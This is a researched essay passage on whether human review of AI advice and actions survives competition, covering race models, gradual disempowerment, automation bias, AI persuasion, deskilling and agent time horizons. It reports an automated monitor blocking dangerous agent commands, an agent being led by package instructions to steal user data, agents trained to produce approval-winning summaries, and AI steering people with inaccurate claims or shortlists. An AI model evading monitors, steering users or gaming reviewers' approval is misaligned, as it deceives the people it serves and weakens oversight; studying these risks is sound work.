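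In May 2026, Google claimed that a few dozen agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan, two computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, objected with three colleagues in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had released neither the code nor the logs. They still counted the experiment as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with almost no human help.

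However, a model that learned by acting doesn't have to act for its users. It can practise on programming problems in an isolated environment and then answer questions in a chat window without access to any other systems. So the argument counts strongly against Karnofsky's picture of a program that calculates from a fixed set of data, but much less against an arrangement in which the AI searches, calculates, tests its code on a separate machine and gives a person its recommendation.

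The exception is knowledge that can be gained only by acting in the world, such as how suppliers react when a payment is late. An AI that can experiment will learn this faster than one that can't, but perhaps still slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a game-playing successor to AlphaGo. Both improved by acting and learning from the results. AlphaZero took a few hours, while the cars took over two decades because developers couldn't let them crash as often as a game program can lose.

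### Two firms and a shared accident

A manager may see the danger in dropping a review and still feel that she has to drop it to stay competitive. A small game, with numbers invented for illustration, shows when she would be right.

Two payment companies, A and B, each decide whether a clerk must approve what the AI does. A company that drops approval gains 4 by winning customers, and its rival loses 4. Each company that drops approval also causes expected accident losses of 6. It bears 2 itself and its rival bears 4, perhaps because a large fraud at one company scares customers away from both. Each cell gives A's result and then B's.

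| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | 0, 0 | −8, 2 |
| A drops approval | 2, −8 | −6, −6 |

If only A drops approval, it gains 4 in business and bears 2 in accident costs, so it ends at 2. B loses 4 in business and bears 4 in accident costs, so it ends at −8. If both drop approval, the competitive gains cancel and each company bears 2 in accident costs from its own choice and 4 from the other's, so each ends at −6. A does better by dropping approval whatever B does, since it gets 2 instead of 0 if B keeps approval and −6 instead of −8 if B drops it. The same is true for B, so both drop approval and end at −6, when each could have had 0 if both had kept it.

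Now suppose that a company bears 5 of the losses it causes and its rival bears 1. Moving alone yields 4 − 5 = −1, which is worse than 0. If the rival has already moved, following it yields −6 and holding back yields −5. Neither company moves, even though the accidents cause the same total losses as before and only the division of those losses has changed.

In general, moving changes a company's own result by its competitive gain minus its own share of the accident loss. Restraint holds when

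own share of the loss > competitive gain

and the harm to the rival doesn't enter into the decision at all.

Making companies pay for the damage they cause would stop them from dropping approval only if the damage exceeds the competitive gain. If the gain is 7 and the damage is 6, a company will drop approval even if it bears the whole loss. Both companies then do so, the gains cancel again, and each still ends at −6. Preventing this would take a penalty larger than the damage, or an agreement that the two companies could enforce.

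Very large accidents cause a different problem, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an expected loss of 6 comes from a 1% chance of losing 600, a company worth 200 has an expected share of only 2, however strict the law is. A company's own interest therefore protects people least against the rarest and worst accidents. A company also acts on its own estimate of its share, and after a year without an accident it may estimate 3 when the share is really 5.

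The game is biased against autonomy in one respect, because it assumes that whatever one company gains, its rival loses. If dropping approval also saved each company 7 in real costs, both would end at +1 and would be right to drop it. The game is also played only once, whereas two companies that compete year after year might deter each other from dropping approval by threatening to retaliate.

### A race with one winner

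In some contests, almost everything goes to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Lowering s can put a team far ahead when μ is small, but it matters less when μ is large because capability then mostly decides the race.

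Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, no matter who causes it. Here e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win, so the expected benefit is ε × s × e/μ. On the other side, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own project riskier by ε, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams go on cutting precautions until the benefit and the cost are equal, which gives

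s = μ / (e × n), or total safety if that comes to more than 1

chance of disaster = 1 − s

With μ = 1 and full enmity, two teams take half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If two teams halve their enmity, the chance falls to zero.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

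| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. When every team knows where the others stand, the leader takes precautions only in proportion to its lead. At full enmity, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks with safety and strong ones don't. Adding teams can then reduce the danger if skill matters enough, because a weak team wins only if all the others are weak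 too. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five.

The winner in this model can't shift the damage to others, since a disaster leaves it with nothing. It still cuts its precautions, because losing the race is also bad. The same problem arises in the two-firm game when the competitive gain is 7, and it is a reason to doubt that companies will be careful once they pay for their own accidents.

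The model is about teams building AI and does not directly cover clerks. It still applies if human review is one of the precautions a team can cut, for instance by letting an AI run and judge experiments that researchers used to check. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. In *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that systems may need some safety to work in the real world at all. If a precaution also makes the product work better, a team that drops it falls behind. The discussion also included a suggestion to add a government regulator to the model.

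### Losing influence without a race

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, consider competition that continues indefinitely. They expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments, managing supplies and allocating resources. Companies with strict human oversight would then fall behind those that hand over control, possibly until they can't compete at all. On this account, a manager can't preserve human review by refusing to drop it, because her company shrinks as customers move to companies without it. This can happen even if nobody misjudges the risk and no AI seeks power.

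Other pressures also favour autonomy. A company can copy an AI for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers pay taxes on labour and follow rules on wages and safety, but few similar taxes or rules apply to AI. Once people expect machines to take over a task, fewer of them learn it and companies stop teaching it. At the payments company, there could be no new junior clerks, and after ten years none of the staff would have experience of spotting forged invoices without help.

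Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that societies serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but even more because economies and states can't run without them. Labour has received around 60% of American national income for over a century. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has good reason to educate them and keep them fairly content. That reason would weaken if it could rely on taxes on AI profits instead. Losing influence in one area would also lead to losing it in others, since companies that grow rich on AI can spend the money on changing laws and opinions. Kulveit and colleagues believe this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, and say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

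An advice-only rule offers limited protection here. The decisions that AI is expected to take over include hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers, and an AI can have most of the influence over each of these by drawing up the shortlist. People could therefore end up deciding very little even if every company kept its rule that a person makes the decision.

Most of this is argument, and it depends on the claim that strict oversight is a crippling handicap, which has little measurement to support it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The objection has some force, because better AI needs chip factories, electricity and investors, which a society in serious disorder might stop supplying. But it is reassuring only if the disorder comes early enough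 for people to recover their influence afterwards.

### Commercial reasons to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor think companies mostly have good commercial reasons to keep AI under control. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using. An AI has to perform well on unimportant tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, and a robot that steals paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail at that earlier stage. In terms of the two-firm game, they believe a company's own share of the loss is usually larger than its competitive gain.

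They also expect adoption to be slow, especially where errors are serious. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as criminal risk and insurance, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. When hospitals adopted a more complex tool, Epic's system for predicting sepsis, it missed two thirds of the cases. Its developers had trained it on data that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been identifying cases that doctors had already recognised. Even in everyday work, generative AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours in August 2024, although 40% of American adults had used it. Those figures are now two years old. They see the same general pattern in electricity, which factories took about forty years to exploit because they had to rebuild around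 it.

They agree with Gwern about requiring a person to approve every action. They think it usually gives up most of the benefit of automation, so either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They expect other controls to last: audits, monitoring that calls a person in when something looks wrong, automatic cut-outs, and limits on what an AI can access. So even the best-known case against Gwern's pessimism supports something closer to supervised autonomy than to a purely advisory role.

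They argue that companies race to the bottom on safety when others bear the harm, as in the American meatpacking and steamboat industries before regulation. Once regulators make companies bear the consequences, they say, the race ends. Their evidence is self-driving cars, where Waymo, the most careful company, pulled ahead while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Social media companies did race to the bottom, since it is very hard to show that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to copy it.

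Four car companies are a small sample, and the careful one, Waymo, may have won for other reasons as well. Even if safety did decide the outcome, Waymo's cars have no driver. Customers and regulators rewarded the company for being reliable, which doesn't require a human driver. Commercial pressure for safety is good evidence that companies will avoid unreliable autonomy, but not that they will keep decisions with people.

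A lot therefore depends on how long agents stay unreliable. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors propose measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind. If the payments company's AI gets 95% of invoices right and always fails on foreign ones, the clerk can take the foreign ones herself. If it fails on a different 5% each time, she has to check everything. But a stable safeguard has to survive improvements in reliability, and a company that keeps its clerk only because the AI is unreliable will have no reason to keep her once it becomes reliable.

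The essay leaves out military AI, where the pressures may be very different. Slow adoption is also no reason to worry less about criminals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. A bank whose attackers have automated may feel it has to let its own defences act without human approval, whatever other banks do.

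The sharpest disagreement is about AI that improves AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting models will overcome the limits they describe. Those limits do look weakest inside an AI laboratory. A laboratory that uses its own model to write training code doesn't have to persuade a hospital to adopt the model or rebuild a factory around it, and it may be under pressure from a rival a few months behind. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect that reliance to grow gradually. They also hold that the risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. That separation is hard to maintain if an AI writes a flaw into its successor, because the laboratory will deploy the flaw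 with the new model.

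## How well people check AI advice and approve AI actions

The earlier calculations for the payments company rest on the assumption that the clerk catches half of the AI's errors. If real reviewers catch only a few, keeping the clerk makes the company only slightly safer than dropping her.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, measured the catch rate for one kind of reviewer. It sells a programming agent, Claude Code, that by default asked users to approve commands before it ran them. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced that default with an automated check, in which a second AI system reads each proposed action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment the company offered in support of the change.

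### One dangerous command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in an environment built for the study, and partway through each session the vendor replaced one of the agent's requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also counted the cases in which only one of the two caught the danger. The other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

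| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

A company that required approval from both the automated check and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check stopped alone. The testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands that got past the check, so human review added very little even where the check had failed.

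About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people and don't track how any one person changed during a session. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in the later group.

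Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the agent and benefits when customers let it run longer. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they might have read less carefully than a programmer whose own database is at risk. Anthropic's article doesn't give the experiment's false alarm rate for either the testers or the check, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

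These rates may not apply to a clerk who reads invoices, but they would greatly change the result of the earlier calculation. With her wages included, a clerk who caught half of the AI's errors was worth employing if a fraud cost more than £60,400. That threshold rises to about £222,000 if she catches 13.6% of the errors, and to £604,000 if she catches 5%.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm the agent did and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that nobody had explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so those who keep manual approval may do riskier work.

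The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got past the automated check, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He gives an example of an attack that he thinks no version of the check could stop. An agent follows a software package's instructions to fetch some model files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data. The command looks routine, so a careful person would probably approve it too. Willison would rather keep agents away from data and tools that could do damage.

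### Plans and single requests

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company's usage data gives this recommendation some support, though the experiment may seem to count against it. Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of whole plans that the agent presents for approval.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if one in a hundred were bad. Rejected plans don't prove vigilance either, since a user may turn down a safe plan because it is slow, ugly or solves the wrong problem. But users who reject 39% of plans must be reading at least some of them. A user also probably has an opinion about the decision in a plan, whereas to judge one command out of two hundred, she has to work out what it is for.

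The payments company could apply this by asking the clerk to approve a monthly payment plan that lists new suppliers and changed bank details together, and then letting the AI make the individual transfers. But the transfers may differ from the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. A person or a program still has to compare the transfers with the plan.

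### Learning whether to trust an adviser

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines both in its review of earlier research. The approval experiment tested something close to errors of commission. A clerk who reads only the invoices that the AI has marked as suspicious can make both kinds of error.

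Most of the older evidence comes from aviation and from systems much simpler than chatbots, which can argue with their users. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with language models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first experiment, the researchers instructed the model to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. They used the fifth conversation to measure how much the participant had come to trust it.

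When participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the assistant that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. Trust tended to start high and fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes.

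The questions were so hard that students in a trial run got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. The participants therefore had little knowledge to check the advice against. An accountant checking advice about a tax rule she knows well should do better. But people often ask for advice because they don't know the answer, which puts them in a similar position to the participants.

The finding about feedback shows that people can learn to judge an AI adviser, but in many consequential tasks they don't get that feedback in time. If the clerk wrongly holds up a good payment, the supplier rings the next day, but if she approves a fraud, she may hear nothing until the real supplier sends a reminder a month later. By then she has approved hundreds more invoices. When an AI advises on preventing a rare disaster, people may get no clear feedback on the advice unless the disaster happens.

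An AI system that helps on average can still give harmful advice. In the experiment in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), participants made a decision, read an AI model's analysis and could then revise their answer. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but all but one of the models also led some people to change a right answer to a wrong one. Some participants changed their minds after the analysis drew attention to one striking cue or made a possible loss vivid. A manager who looked only at average accuracy would miss the harmful advice and see no reason to check for it.

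According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, which suggests that a company can reduce it. One method is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires in software security. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. Explanations are less dependable, because they can make people rely on the AI more and help mainly when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. For example, a clerk can quickly check an explanation that points to the invoice line where the account number changed, but can't easily check a paragraph about why the supplier seems trustworthy.

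### When the AI is better than its checker

A person and an AI might catch each other's mistakes and so do better together than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by pooling 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results apply directly to advisory AI.

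To compare different tasks, they used a measure called Hedges' g:

g = (average score of the pair − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation

with a small correction for small samples. Compared with people working alone, the pairs did clearly better, at g = 0.64. But compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse, at g = −0.23. Tasks that involved choosing between set options had a loss of −0.27. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, had a gain of 0.19, but there were few of them and the gain could be due to chance.

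The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One set of experiments in the review used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks, two of which show the contrast:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person deciding with AI advice |
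|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are barely better than chance often overrule good advice and accept bad advice because they can't tell the difference. If that is right, human review becomes less useful as AI improves, even if reviewers work just as hard. A task can move from the first row of the table to the second without anyone changing the rule that a person decides.

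These experiments are now more than three years old, and few of them involved language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 puts the average human-AI pair at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone.

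AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers. The human authors checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, and warn that the agents may have misread some studies.

Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier results. For example, the AI could match invoices to orders while the clerk phones any supplier whose bank details have changed. The clerk would then add information the AI doesn't have, and she wouldn't need to be better than the AI at matching invoices.

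These averages don't settle whether to keep a reviewer where the worst errors are catastrophic, because they may give a missed fraud no more weight than a late payment. But a company that keeps a reviewer to prevent the worst errors would have to show that she stops them, and the approval experiment gives little reason to assume she does.

### Advice that persuades

An oracle can pursue a goal through its answers only if people are persuaded by what it writes. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI changes people's views in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals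 of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
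| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After two four-hour sessions, the AI still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, compared with 21.3 pence for the AI.

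The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants also couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied.

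Most of the effect faded, with an initial shift of 12.9 points falling to 1.9 five to ten months later. That is reassuring about elections, but much less so about decisions made soon after reading the AI's advice, such as when a manager signs a contract the same day.

The researchers had told these models to persuade, while a payments adviser has no such instruction. The participants were volunteers in an online survey about public policy, not professionals checking advice in their own field. The experiments therefore don't show that AI advisers are steering their users now, but they do show that an adviser made to steer people, by a bad training signal or a dishonest owner, could probably do it without lying more skilfully than a person. They also suggest keeping recommendations short as a simple precaution. A reader can check 12 claims more easily than 37, although AI limited to human length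 and speed still moved opinion about as much as a coached debater did.

An AI that draws up a shortlist can steer a decision without arguing for anything. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion piece with no measurements, the company executive Tony Bader gives the example of a recruiter who approves such a list. She can study every name on it and still miss the best candidate if the AI left that person out.

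### Losing the skill to check

Even a reviewer who starts out better than the AI may not stay better. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors there, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and compared the examinations they performed without the AI in the three months before it arrived with those they performed without it in the three months after. The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, according to Zhou's *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025).

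This was an observational study of past records, so the researchers couldn't assign the same mix of patients to both periods, and something other than the AI may have caused the fall. They adjusted for known differences, such as age and sex. The later group contained more men, who have more adenomas, so detection should have risen. But the researchers didn't report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. Zhou also notes that it is unclear how all the later patients came to be examined without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season or a longer trend could explain the change, and its search found no other study with direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination hardly changed.

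A Norwegian trial published in June 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group had clearly gained or lost skill by the end. However, some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest change.

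Both studies may be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after the AI had been taken away, while the Polish doctors were still using it for their other patients. People may look less carefully while they have an AI and recover once it is gone. The Polish situation is the relevant one for the safety of advisory AI, because a clerk who checks an AI works with it every day. Neither study measured how well people notice when the AI is wrong, which is the skill the clerk needs most.

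Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom had earlier opposed building fully autonomous agents, argue that human oversight is also at risk because "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared in the rare emergency when they have to step in. They say AI agents make this worse by producing plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them, while users are also trying to do their own work. Users begin to approve by habit, and the less they do themselves, the less they understand what they are approving.

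Mitchell and colleagues add that the problem could reinforce itself through training. Developers often train and evaluate agents using signals of user approval. A tired reviewer quickly approves a plan with a confident summary that is easy to skim. If training treats that approval as success, it encourages more such summaries, even if nobody intends this, and the next reviewer finds less to question. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and give no measurements of it in a deployed agent. Their evidence for lost skill is also uneven, since it includes developers' own accounts of losing concentration and early results from brain recordings of people writing essays.

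They propose remedies in six groups, which would look something like this in the payments company.

| Group | Example for the clerk |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | She records her own view of an unusual invoice before she sees the AI's |
| Decision design | She reviews related payments together, after software has done the routine checks |
| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants known errors and counts how many she catches |
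| Training and exercises | She regularly processes invoices without the AI |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes enforced breaks and shares long reviews with a colleague |
| Role design | Her bonus doesn't depend on how many payments she clears |

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan already under way. Jones and colleagues found that people did adapt when they saw how often the assistant was wrong, which suggests that the objection is partly right. Planted errors could supply that feedback. If a company adds ten false invoices a month and tells the clerk the same day which ones she missed, she gets regular practice at spotting fraud, and the company learns whether she catches nearer 50% or 5% of them. The method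 covers only errors that somebody thought to plant, and Mitchell and colleagues admit that it is a form of workplace surveillance that managers could misuse.

Others object that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but doubt that any interface can eliminate exhaustion. Another objection is that well-aligned AI won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that training on human preferences can't replace oversight if the people giving the ratings are worn down themselves.

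They also note that users may dislike the features that reduce over-reliance. Employers may dislike them too. If the clerk spends one day in five processing invoices by hand to keep her skills, each invoice she reviews on the other four days costs up to a quarter more in wages, and a competitor that skips the exercise saves that money straight away.

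## What AI agents do when tests let them act

A company thinking of replacing a clerk with an AI agent needs to know how often the agent would finish the work correctly and whether it would stay within its instructions when the work got difficult. Researchers study both by giving an agent tools and a task and recording what it does.

### The length of task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability with a *time horizon*, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It uses over a hundred tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has timed skilled people on most of them. An agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The agent's *50% time horizon* is how long people take on tasks where the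 curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success, and its *80% time horizon* is the same measure for an 80% chance.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for a person, and that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can work unattended for two hours.

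In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. A year later METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon is much shorter, with published figures ranging from about 3 hours to the 4 hours given in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. These numbers are rough because when a model solves nearly every task, METR has little evidence of where its limit lies. METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR calls any estimate above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

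For consequential tasks, even 80% is far too low. The curve has roughly this form, where t is the human working time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

With h at 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours, k is 1. The model would then succeed at 94% of one-hour tasks and reach 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. If the 80% horizon is 3 hours, the 99% horizon drops below 4 minutes. These 99% figures extrapolate well beyond the data. METR publishes no 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. Still, the payments company was considering a system that gets one invoice in 10,000 wrong, and a 16-hour horizon is almost no help in assessing an error rate that low.

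METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where success depends on judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both weaknesses would affect an AI that only gives advice as much as one that acts.

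Success rates are also lower on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, estimates how often agents complete its researchers' real tasks by themselves. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

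Naam calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an allowance for unclear requests and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an expert who knows it might finish the task up to ten times faster. The benchmark tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can score. Naam is surely right that nobody should treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job to hand over. But OpenAI's own rates roughly doubled in seven months, so a company that keeps its clerk because agents fail at real work should expect that reason to weaken.

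### How errors add up

Long tasks are harder partly because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step therefore has about a 37% chance of completing 100 steps.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
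| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that the agent never fixes a mistake. If it notices and fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand leaves an uncorrected error, and its chance of completing a 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%.

Recent agents do repair their mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and asked models to take control of its research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Any run that long will include errors. The models formed hypotheses, tested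 them, and built or repaired their own tools as they went.

AISI attached many caveats, including that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that no human defenders were watching the network, and that a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than it intended. The result is stronger evidence of the models' persistence than of what would happen to a well-defended company.

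METR's data contradict the other assumption, that errors are independent. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only one task in 64. Success evidently depends much more on which task the agent gets than on luck.

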